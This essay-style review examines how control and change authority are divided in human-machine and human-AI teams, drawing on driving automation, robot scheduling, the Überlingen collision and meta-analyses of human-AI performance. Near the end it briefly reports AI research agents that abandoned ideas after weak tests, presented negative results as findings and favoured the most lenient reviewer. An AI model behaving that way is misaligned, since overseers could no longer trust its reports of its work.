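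In trading, control of a task passes completely from one team member to another. This works well in a cockpit, where only one pilot should be flying, but a handover can fail. If the driver of an automated car believes that the automation is steering, while the software is set for the driver to steer, nobody steers. If both try to steer, they work against each other. HAVEit's engineers considered the first mistake more dangerous, because a car that nobody steers may crash, whereas a driver who feels the automation pulling at the wheel can switch to a less automated mode.

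HAVEit's automation therefore kept driving until it had clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver didn't respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop and waited. For example, if a car will reach the limit of its automation's abilities in 12 seconds and needs 5 seconds to stop safely, it can wait up to 7 seconds for the driver before braking.

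In blending, both members act at once and the system combines their commands. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) explains this kind of shared control with the example of two people carrying a table. A robot could replace one of them and share control by sensing obstacles and steering the table away from them. A simple wagon would take some of the weight but wouldn't control where the table goes.

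The simplest way to blend two commands is a weighted average:

*u* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*m*,

where *h* is the human's command, *m* is the machine's, *u* is what the system does, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. Trading is the special case in which *a* jumps between 0 and 1. In both cases, change authority amounts to the right to alter *a*.

Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide road, and a car must turn at least 6 degrees to either side to avoid it. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left, which counts as −10, and the automation steers 10 degrees to the right. With *a* at 0.6, the car's steering angle is

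0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2 degrees.

The car turns slightly left and hits the van, although either command alone would have avoided the van. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same result.

Blending works better when the two members have the same plan and make different small errors. If a bend requires a steering angle of 5 degrees, and the driver steers 8 while the automation steers 4, a weight of 0.25 on the driver's command and 0.75 on the automation's gives exactly the right angle. A system that blends commands therefore has to recognise when the members disagree about the plan, and then let one of them decide. Flemisch and colleagues list settling such conflicts as one characteristic of good cooperation between people and machines.

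### Three ways to assign change authority

When a person has change authority, nobody else can alter the arrangement without that person's knowledge. The person can also take account of things the machine can't detect, such as a passenger who feels unwell. But the person has to notice that a change is needed and have time to make it, and a driver who has fallen asleep can do neither. In a trauma unit, a senior doctor can take the lead back from a struggling trainee, but most drivers have nobody beside them who can take over.

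A machine with change authority can switch control within a fraction of a second. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe systems that continually reassess who should lead and who should assist, based on how informative and reliable the signals from the human and the robot are. Such a system has to assess the person's state as well as the task. A person who doesn't notice the switch may carry on as if the old arrangement still applied.

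The members can also share change authority, so that one proposes a switch and the other has to agree. Both then know about the change, which prevents many failed handovers. But agreement takes time, and a member who doesn't answer can block the switch, so the designer needs to decide what happens in that case.

Whether to wait for consent before transferring control depends partly on the reason for the transfer. Some transfers are mandatory, because the member in control can no longer do the job. Others are discretionary, because another member could do it better or more safely. Waiting for consent usually does little harm when the transfer is discretionary, but it can be dangerous when the transfer is mandatory.

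HAVEit combined all three methods. Drivers could switch to any available mode, while the automation could normally only propose changes. The automation could start handing control to the driver if it was about to meet conditions it couldn't handle, or if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could take more control to brake in an emergency, or when the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms.

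The engineers gave responsibility as their reason for handing control to a drowsy driver, though it seems odd to give the driver more of the work just when they have become less able to do it. The safe stop protected drivers who didn't respond. Drivers in the project's tests understood and accepted these handovers, which is encouraging, but people who know they are being tested may be more alert than people driving home at night.

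### When the member with more reserves sets the division

Designers usually decide in advance who has change authority. Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, suggest that it may instead end up with whichever member has more ability to spare. They start from IMBA, a German method that rates people's abilities and the demands of a job on the same numerical scale. Employers use it mainly to find suitable work for people with disabilities.

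A capability delta is the gap between the two ratings:

*δ* = what the task requires − what the team can do.

A positive delta means the team falls short, and a negative one means it has ability to spare. Suppose a task requires a lifting rating of 4, and a worker is rated 3. A robot can supply the missing 1 because their forces add up. Most abilities don't add up like this. If the worker can't reach an object on a high shelf, the robot has to be able to reach it on its own.

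If neither member can close a gap directly, the team may be able to use a related ability instead. For example, a worker who can't bend far forward may reach a part by stretching an arm further. In the method, this lowers the requirement for one ability and raises it for another in which the team has reserves.

Mandischer and colleagues argue that one member usually limits what the team can do, and the member with more usable reserves, typically the machine, compensates. They therefore expect the machine to decide how to divide control in most teams of this kind. They cite a study by Fügener and colleagues as evidence that teams of people and AI perform better when the AI is in charge of changing who has control.

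They acknowledge that their expectation conflicts with the principle that nobody should have more authority than ability. Frank Flemisch, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop that principle. They don't resolve the conflict, and they describe the resulting arrangement as "unbalanced".

Whether there is a conflict depends on which ability matters. A robot with plenty of spare lifting capacity can lift, so letting it lift doesn't break the principle. But deciding how much the worker should lift takes a different ability, which includes judging the worker's strength, fatigue and wishes. Similarly, a crane can lift far more than its operator, but the operator decides what to lift. The member with more reserves has to compensate, but the other member can still decide how much help to accept.

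The paper's trial supports this objection. A man with paraplegia assembled parts with and without help from a robot arm. When he worked alone, he had to stretch far out of his seat to fetch a part, supporting himself with his other arm. The robot then brought the part to where he could reach it without moving his trunk. His posture improved a lot, but he disliked the help because the task had become too easy. He did like the help with screws, which he could hardly hold. The robot put each screw in its hole, and he operated the screwdriver.

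The robot's reserves were large enough for both tasks, so nobody could tell from them that the participant wanted help with only one. One participant isn't enough to establish what most workers would prefer, but his case shows that closing a gap in ability can take away work that a person wants to do.

### Letting a robot schedule the team

People don't always want to keep control of the schedule, however. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) asked 24 people to each lead a human assistant and a mobile robot in building a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Both people could fetch and assemble kits, but the robot could only fetch them. Only one team member could use each fetching station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

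Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose only their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all the tasks. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, so participants didn't control the whole schedule even when they assigned every task.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average scheduling time | Average assembly time |
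|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Scheduling and assembly together took 897 seconds when the participant assigned every task and 550 when the robot did. Of the 347 seconds saved, 285 came from faster scheduling. A factory that used the same schedule for weeks would gain much less from faster scheduling. Participants also had little practice at assigning tasks, and might have become faster. The 62 seconds saved in assembly are more relevant to a factory, because the team would save them every time it built the model.

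Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to do the assigning. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One participant found it a headache to compare times and plan for three team members. Another, who preferred to stay in charge, said there was something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers. Others suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people overrule it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

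Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader in place of the robot. To make the comparison fair, the co-leader fetched at the robot's slow pace and pretended to work out a schedule on paper, while the same software produced it. Participants trusted and respected the human co-leader more than earlier participants had the robot, but they cared less about how much authority the co-leader had. Their answers differed clearly between the three arrangements on only two questions, about how satisfied they were with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible.

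Participants may have valued the robot's scheduling partly because it fetched slowly and couldn't assemble anything, so planning was the most useful thing it did. People who choose their own tasks may also divide work badly with a robot. When participants shared the decision with the robot, they gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. With the human co-leader, they gave themselves about 11% less.

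The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with the robot and had no reason to fear that it would take their jobs. Factory workers who have to follow a robot's schedule for years might mind the loss of control more. Whoever assigned the tasks also did so for the whole round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when control changes partway through.

### Two operators and eight robots

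*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) describes an experiment in which pairs of operators could change their arrangement while they worked. Fourteen pairs of students used tablets and smartphones to direct eight small robots in moving two objects into place to form a structure. The robots had to carry each object to roughly the right area and then push it into its exact position.

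With assigned roles, one operator handled only the carrying and the other only the positioning. Each worked in a separate part of the field and could give only one kind of command. The first could choose where an object should go and leave the robots to carry it there, while the second directed robots individually. With equal roles, both could work anywhere and give either kind of command. If they sent different commands to the same robot, it followed the latest one, and the operators had to settle the disagreement by talking.

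The median completion time was 7.93 minutes with equal roles and 10.63 minutes with assigned roles, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). The reported test result implies that ten of the 14 pairs were faster with equal roles and four were slower. The preference for equal roles was much clearer, as 25 of the 28 participants chose them.

The experiment also gives a plausible reason for that preference. With assigned roles, the operator who handled the carrying had much less to do and became easily distracted. With equal roles, the operators usually took one object each, and whoever finished first helped the other without needing anyone's permission.

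Equal roles also gave each operator more kinds of command, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the roles from that of the extra commands. Patel and Pinciroli argue that the roles made the difference, because operators who were free to choose mostly used the commands that the assigned roles would have required at each stage. The two students in each pair also had equivalent skills, and a pair in which only one person knew how to position the robots would have gained less from the right to swap.

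### The Überlingen collision

In the robot experiment, the latest command took priority, which did little harm because the operators could talk and correct a mistake. On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner received two opposite orders and had less than a minute to choose between them. The airliner collided with a Boeing 757 near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, examined the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

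The Tupolev was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was flying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Their paths crossed at night at the same cruising altitude. Each aircraft had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

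TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At about the same time, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to avoid a collision. One of the crew pointed out that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

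The aircraft might have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS would have sent one up and the other down. If the Boeing had stayed at its original 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as the controller asked, they would have been about 1,100 feet apart vertically. The disaster happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. As in the case of the car that hit the van, both plans were sensible, but the system carried out only part of each.

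No single international rule clearly settled which order the crews should follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the international regulations on responding to such warnings ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. James Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that US rules already gave TCAS priority over a controller, while the international rules did not address the matter. He adds that two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in much the same circumstances in January 2001, when a controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots avoided a collision only because they saw each other.

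The missing rule wasn't the only cause. The BFU also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled air traffic in the area, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. A better-run control centre might have separated the aircraft long before TCAS had to intervene.

The BFU concluded that once TCAS has issued an order, the only procedure open to the crew is to follow it. In the passage that FlightGlobal quotes, the agency accepts that a crew may therefore have to depart from a controller's instructions until the danger has passed. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

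The rule gives the machine's order priority only briefly, and only on whether to climb or descend. One reason for choosing the machine is that TCAS gives both crews coordinated orders, whereas the controller had instructed only one crew. Pilots still fly the planes, so the rule works only if they know it and trust it enough to obey at once.

### What standards require

Rules about who may take control are spread across many documents. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into 21 kinds. The sources include research papers, standards from NASA, the FAA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a report from MITRE, a US research organisation. The next table paraphrases five of the requirements that deal most directly with changes of control.

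| Issue | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The system indicates whether a person or the machine should perform an operation at a given time | FAA |
| Changes of mode | The system notifies the operator when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes | NASA |
| Taking over | The operator can override the automation and take partial or full manual control | MITRE |
| Reaching a safety limit | The system takes protective action or asks the operator to take control safely | NASA |
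| Restarting | After a detected failure, autonomous operation resumes only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace | ISO |

Most of these requirements either leave the authority to change who is in control with people or ensure that people know about a change. But the FAA standard also says that adaptive automation, which adjusts how much it does, should step in once a user ignores a critical amount of information. This gives the machine some authority to change who is in control, because a person who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to ask for help. The standard also recommends that early warnings of a failure allow for the time the user will need to adjust to the extra work.

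Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on a second collection of 448 requirements from six fields, including healthcare, aviation and manufacturing. Only four dealt with overriding or shutting down a machine, three with starting or restarting it, and one with recovering from a failure. These eight make up less than 2% of the collection, compared with about 7% of the first. The researchers conclude that specifications cover too little of what happens when something goes wrong.

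That conclusion is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it, because one clear rule about overriding a machine may be enough, while a safe workspace can need dozens of detailed ones. In addition, the researchers chose the second set of sources to cover a range of fields, so its proportions may not be typical of the specifications companies use.

Five specialists who reviewed the categories questioned the assumption that control should flow mainly from people to robots. They pointed out that a robot may need to guide a person, or temporarily overrule one, when the person makes a mistake or time is short. Similarly, in aviation, a TCAS order already takes priority over a controller's instruction.

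## How mixed teams perform under different divisions of roles

A mixed team can do better than its people do alone and still do worse than its best member. If a hospital's doctors find 70% of fractures, an AI system finds 85%, and the two together find 80%, the system has helped the doctors, but the hospital would find more fractures by using the system alone.

Researchers call it human augmentation when a team of people and AI does better than the people alone, and human-AI synergy when the team does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. An employer who hears that AI "improves performance" would need to ask which of the two the speaker means.

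### Comparing a team with its best member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses research on two tasks that show a team can perform better or worse than its best member. In one task people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they had to identify birds. They saw each item together with an AI system's prediction and then gave their own answer. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

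The first three rows of the table are published results. The other rows are estimates that assume the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and that the team is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong.

| Out of 100 items | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone is right | 55 | 81 |
| AI alone is right | 73 | 73 |
| Person with AI is right | 69 | 90 |
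| Both would be right alone | 40 | 59 |
| Only one would be right alone | 48 | 36 |
| Team is right when only one would be | 29 | 31 |

The team's score depends on how the person handles the items that only the person or only the AI would get right. There were 48 of these among the hotel reviews. People would have got 33 right by always following the AI, but they chose for themselves and got 29. For the birds, there were 36 such items, and people would have got 22 right by always trusting their own judgement. They got 31 by accepting some of the AI's answers and rejecting others.

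Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species, whereas someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This explanation fits the results on both tasks, but two are too few to establish it.

Comparing a team with its best member isn't always the right test. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the employer needs to know only whether the AI helps that person. People may also prevent rare but very serious errors that hardly affect average accuracy. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers identify the best member after seeing the results. If the person and the AI are about equally good, the team is compared with whichever was luckier in the experiment.

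### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored differently, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

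On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than their best member (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone helped to explain the variation, as did the kind of task. When the person was better, the team usually did better than both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). On tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, teams did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19). That gain came from only 34 results and could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

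Other features that designers often work on made no clear difference, including whether the AI explained its answers or reported how confident it was.

More than 95% of the systems behind these averages divided roles in the same way, with a person making the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Both members usually worked on the whole problem, so the person mainly contributed by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some subtasks to the person and others to the AI. Their four results showed an average gain of 0.22 over the best member, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a substantial loss.

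The 2024 analysis is therefore good evidence that people often make poor use of advice from a better-informed machine, but much weaker evidence about teams whose members each have a separate part of the job.

### Newer studies of generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, considered only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and almost none of the studies they found were in the 2024 analysis.

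| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results comparing the team with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Results comparing the team with its best member | 370 | 171 |
| Average difference from the best member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses show the same pattern. Their confidence intervals overlap and they cover different tasks, so they aren't evidence that teams are getting worse compared with their best member. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

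Most experiments on generative AI can't show whether a team beats its best member, because only 54 of them test the AI alone. The large increase in papers has therefore produced much more evidence about whether AI helps people than about whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

The 2024 analysis found that when the person was stronger than the AI, the team did better than either alone by a comfortable margin. Newer studies cast some doubt on this finding. In them, teams outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Employers therefore can't assume that a skilled person will always gain from having an AI adviser.

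Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the labour, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks, was associated with better results against both standards. The *p*-value was 0.031 for the comparison with the best member. However, they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from others in other ways. The researchers present the result as a reason to run controlled experiments.

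The review used a new method in which AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new work appears. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. These checks are encouraging but small, and no outside team has repeated them yet.

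People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that few of the studies gave participants much opportunity to learn, for example by telling them whether their answers were correct. In studies that gave this feedback, teams did somewhat better relative to their best member working alone. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also received feedback and with losses when they didn't.

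This could be why explanations made no difference on average in 2024. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound plausible, and a person who never learns the outcome cannot learn which explanations to trust. Leaders in the older experiments on staff advice had a similar problem, since they had to learn how much weight to give each adviser. But the re-analysis compares different studies, so feedback may not have caused the gains.

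### Giving the machine a role of its own

A 2019 experiment tested whether roles matter by changing them while keeping the task the same. Its 24 participants each worked with a teammate to defend a base using several simulated unmanned vehicles. In the operator-driven arrangement, the participant supervised the teammate's work. In the role-driven arrangement, the two worked as a team and divided the tasks by role. Some participants had a human teammate and others had an autonomous one. Each participant completed four 30-minute missions, using both arrangements at two levels of difficulty.

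Teams performed better on every measure with the role-driven arrangement, and their workload was lower. Teams with an autonomous teammate performed about as well as those with a human one, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a study of 24 people. Human pairs communicated more, and participants rated human teammates more trustworthy and reliable.

This result differs from that of the Blocks World experiment, where a more autonomous agent reduced its partner's burden but did not reliably make the team faster. That agent did not share its plans, whereas the control station in the base-defence experiment had a task management display designed to help teammates coordinate. The display may explain why independent roles worked better in the base-defence experiment, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

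The benefit also appeared in human pairs, who worked under the same two arrangements. Part of the disadvantage of supervising may therefore be that one person has to direct another member while doing a job of their own. The experiment did not test the autonomous system alone, so it can't show whether the mixed teams did better than their best member.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI model in three roles in a bargaining game. Three players start with coloured chips, whose values differ from player to player. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accept or decline. The game ends after nine turns, and players keep whatever value they have gained.

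As an adviser, the AI recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI, so they always kept change authority, even when they gave the delegate full control of a move.

The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each group played one game with each kind of help, in varying order. A group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest possible. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% in an earlier study, and the AI achieved 59.5% in simulations where it played every position.

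| Role of the AI | Participants who would choose it again | Offers made with its help | Change in group success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% of participants would have preferred no AI. Participants liked the adviser best, although their groups seemed to gain most from the delegate. One participant praised the adviser because "I still have full control".

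Adding the changes to the earlier groups' 53.7% gives about 54% with the adviser, 56% with the coach and 62% with the delegate. Only the delegate groups scored higher than the AI playing alone, and their lead of under three points is too small to show that they were better.

Even the gain over people alone is uncertain. The delegate's effect is reported as significant in the paper's summary, but correcting for three comparisons raised the *p*-value from 0.033 to 0.10. The groups without AI also came from a separate study with the same recruitment rules, pay and game, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

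Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the roles to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% of players changed their offer after reading the coach's comments. Players using the coach kept their original decision on whether to accept someone else's offer 96% of the time.

This filter seems to explain only part of the difference. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help were worth 3.20 to the two traders combined, nearly as much as the 3.29 for offers made by the delegate. There were about as many of each, so players seem to have lost little by editing the AI's offers. The larger difference was in offers that players made without any AI, which were worth 2.68 in games with the adviser and 3.11 in games with the delegate. If these unaided offers had been equally good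 in both, about 85% of the difference in average value per trade would have disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the trades available to everyone, but the adviser's offers were just as good and as common and had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may instead have been more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control of the move, which would explain why the unaided offers were better.

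The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. Players with the adviser or coach had to read its response and decide what to do in the time left, while the delegate made the move for them. The adviser might have done better in a slower game.

Preferring the adviser wasn't necessarily a mistake. The delegate's estimated benefit to an individual player was about 16% of what players without AI gained. Participants earned an average bonus of $4.50, so that improvement would have been worth less than a dollar. Some people may reasonably give up that much to make their own decisions, especially as nobody had told them the AI was better at the game. In the Lego experiment, by contrast, people were happy to let a robot plan the work, perhaps because planning was a chore and the result didn't depend on their private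 interests.

A player's choice can also affect the rest of the group, so individual preferences are a poor guide to which role serves everyone best. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI acts unless the player vetoes its move within a short time.

### Whether AI preserves or erodes specialised roles

The players in the negotiation experiment all had the same job, but people in most companies have different training, and AI may change how much those differences matter. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment on this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned hundreds of technical and commercial specialists to work on new product ideas either alone or in a pair with one specialist of each kind, with or without generative AI.

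People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI.

AI made roles less specialised, or more "divisional" in the terms used for human teams, because technical and commercial staff could do more of each other's work. A technical specialist, for example, could draft the commercial part of a proposal without waiting for a colleague.

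However, someone who can draft a plan with AI may not be able to tell whether it is sound. A chemist who uses AI to write a pricing strategy may, like the people judging hotel reviews, know too little to tell when the AI is wrong. When the AI suggests a formula, the chemist is more like the people identifying birds. If the company stops consulting its commercial specialists because the chemist's proposals now look complete, it may lose the people best able to find mistakes in them. The experiment measured the quality of proposals, not the success of finished products, so it could not show how often this happens.

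Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent and asked them to create advertisements for a think tank. People working with an agent did less of the text editing themselves, communicated more about the content, and produced more advertisements per person than the human pairs did. Their text was better than that of the human pairs, but their images were worse. When the advertisements ran online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

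In this experiment, AI took over some of the writing, and people spent more of their effort directing it. This created a new division of labour, even though the participants did not come from separate professions. The difference between text and images suggests that teams would do better if the agent wrote and people took more responsibility for the images, but the experiment did not test this.

AI can therefore make people's skills overlap more while making their daily tasks less alike. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that specialists can depend less on each other for a first draft, but not that the company needs fewer kinds of expertise, because someone still has to recognise a bad commercial plan or an impossible formula. Neither experiment tested AI alone, so neither shows whether the people improved on what AI would have produced without them.

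### Five types of human-AI team

A manager who wants to use these results has to decide whether the teams in the experiments were similar enough to their own. In their review, Hughes and Habli grouped studies by how team members depend on each other, whether they can swap roles, who leads and how they communicate, and found five main types of team.

| Type | Members | How they work | Who leads | Studies |
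|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn, with different roles | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All together, with different roles | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, with different roles | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, with the same role | Shared | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All together, with the same role | Shared | 3 |

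The reconnaissance team with an AI navigator is an example of ad hoc dependency, and a person and an AI playing *Rocket League* together are an example of paired equanimity. The other 12 studies did not fit any of the five types.

Hughes and Habli argue that findings are unlikely to transfer between types of team that have little in common. For example, a study of how two players share the lead in *Rocket League* offers little guidance for a program that suggests labels to a person who always makes the final choice. They also warn against relying on team size, since three of the five types consist of one person and one AI.

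The warning is sensible, but Hughes and Habli compared how teams were organised and did not compare how well they performed. The base-defence experiment gives some direct support, because performance changed when the same people did the same kind of mission under a different arrangement. It also shows that a team's type can change, since a designer who gives an autonomous teammate its own role may turn a team with one leader into one that shares the lead.

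It is safer to ask whether the cause of a result would also be present in the new team. Most of the teams in the 2024 meta-analysis resembled the AI assistant type, and they could lose accuracy when a person chose the wrong one of two answers. A quiz team that has to agree on a single answer could fail in the same way. The reconnaissance team is less prone to this because the pilot and the photographer don't produce rival answers to the same question. It can still fail if the navigator leaves out a target, but an average from label-checking tasks is almost no help in estimating how often that happens.

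The negotiation results are also hard to apply elsewhere. None of the studies that Hughes and Habli reviewed involved negotiation, and the three players in *Choose Your Agent* had partly conflicting interests. A delegate that makes bolder offers may help people who are too cautious about trading. There is no reason to expect the same benefit from a delegate that diagnoses patients, because a doctor's caution may be justified.

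Experiments also differ from workplaces in how much experience people have with the system. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies and found that researchers had concentrated on how teams assign roles and coordinate, and had paid much less attention to how teams form and how they improve over the long term. Someone who has used a system for a year may know which of its answers to doubt, or may have stopped checking them.

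An organisation can learn more about its team by recording what happens when its members disagree. If a hospital notes the doctor's first opinion, the AI's answer, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis, it can see how often the doctor was right to overrule the AI. The doctor has to give the first opinion before seeing the AI's answer, or the record won't show what the doctor would have decided alone.

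## Handing long tasks to AI agents: approval, review and the right to stop

Players in the bargaining game chose on every turn whether to use the AI, but someone who gives an AI agent a long task makes far fewer choices. The agent may work for hours or days before anyone looks at the result, and by then it has made hundreds of small decisions without asking. The people in charge have to decide beforehand what the agent may decide alone, when it must wait for a person's approval, and who can stop it while it works.

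### Mapping activities, actors and authority

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) proposes a way to write down such an arrangement for research that people and AI share. For each activity, the designer names the actors who perform it and those with authority over the decisions it involves. An actor can be a person, an AI agent or a group.

Authority applies to particular actions, such as proposing, approving, redirecting or stopping work, so a team member may have the right to propose an experiment but not to approve it. The designer also has to decide who may change the rules, such as whose approval an activity needs.

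Zheng and colleagues apply the mapping to three systems. In Virtual Lab, an agent acting as principal investigator (the head of a laboratory) leads scientific discussions among AI agents. AutoResearchClaw takes a project through a series of stages, and Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses. The next table rearranges their descriptions to show each right separately.

| System and activity | Who does it | Who may propose | Who may approve or redirect | Who may stop it |
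|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab: set the direction | Human researcher | Human researcher | Human researcher, through high-level feedback | Not specified |
| Virtual Lab: discuss and analyse | Lead agent and scientist agents | The agents | Lead agent, within the researcher's direction | Not specified |
| AutoResearchClaw: run the stages | AI agents | AI agents | AI agents between checkpoints, a person at them | A person, at checkpoints |
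| Co-Scientist: generate and rank hypotheses | Specialised AI agents | AI agents | A scientist, who selects hypotheses for experiments | Not specified |

The empty entries mean that the mapping assigns nobody the job of stopping these systems, though anyone with access to the computer can presumably switch it off. If three researchers share a Virtual Lab project and one notices at midnight that the agents are pursuing a mistaken idea, she needs to know whether she may end the discussion or has to wait for a colleague.

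AutoResearchClaw has several modes, which differ in where and how often people take part. A researcher with a checkpoint after every stage has much more control than one who sees only the finished paper, even though both use the same software and agents.

In Co-Scientist, the agents propose hypotheses and the scientist approves them, but the agents also rank the hypotheses, which gives them some authority. If they generate 300 and the scientist reads only the ten they rank highest, the agents have in effect rejected the other 290.

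### Why a critic may be unable to halt the work

Developers often give agents labels such as planner, critic or coder. A label describes what an agent should contribute but may not define its rights. Zheng and colleagues point out that a critic can identify a problem without having the authority to stop the workflow.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

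Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering almost unaided, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the research questions. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings.

Each agent had a critic, a second AI agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the critics never accepted a draft. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but didn't rethink their data or methods. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The agent under review was free to decide how much each criticism mattered.

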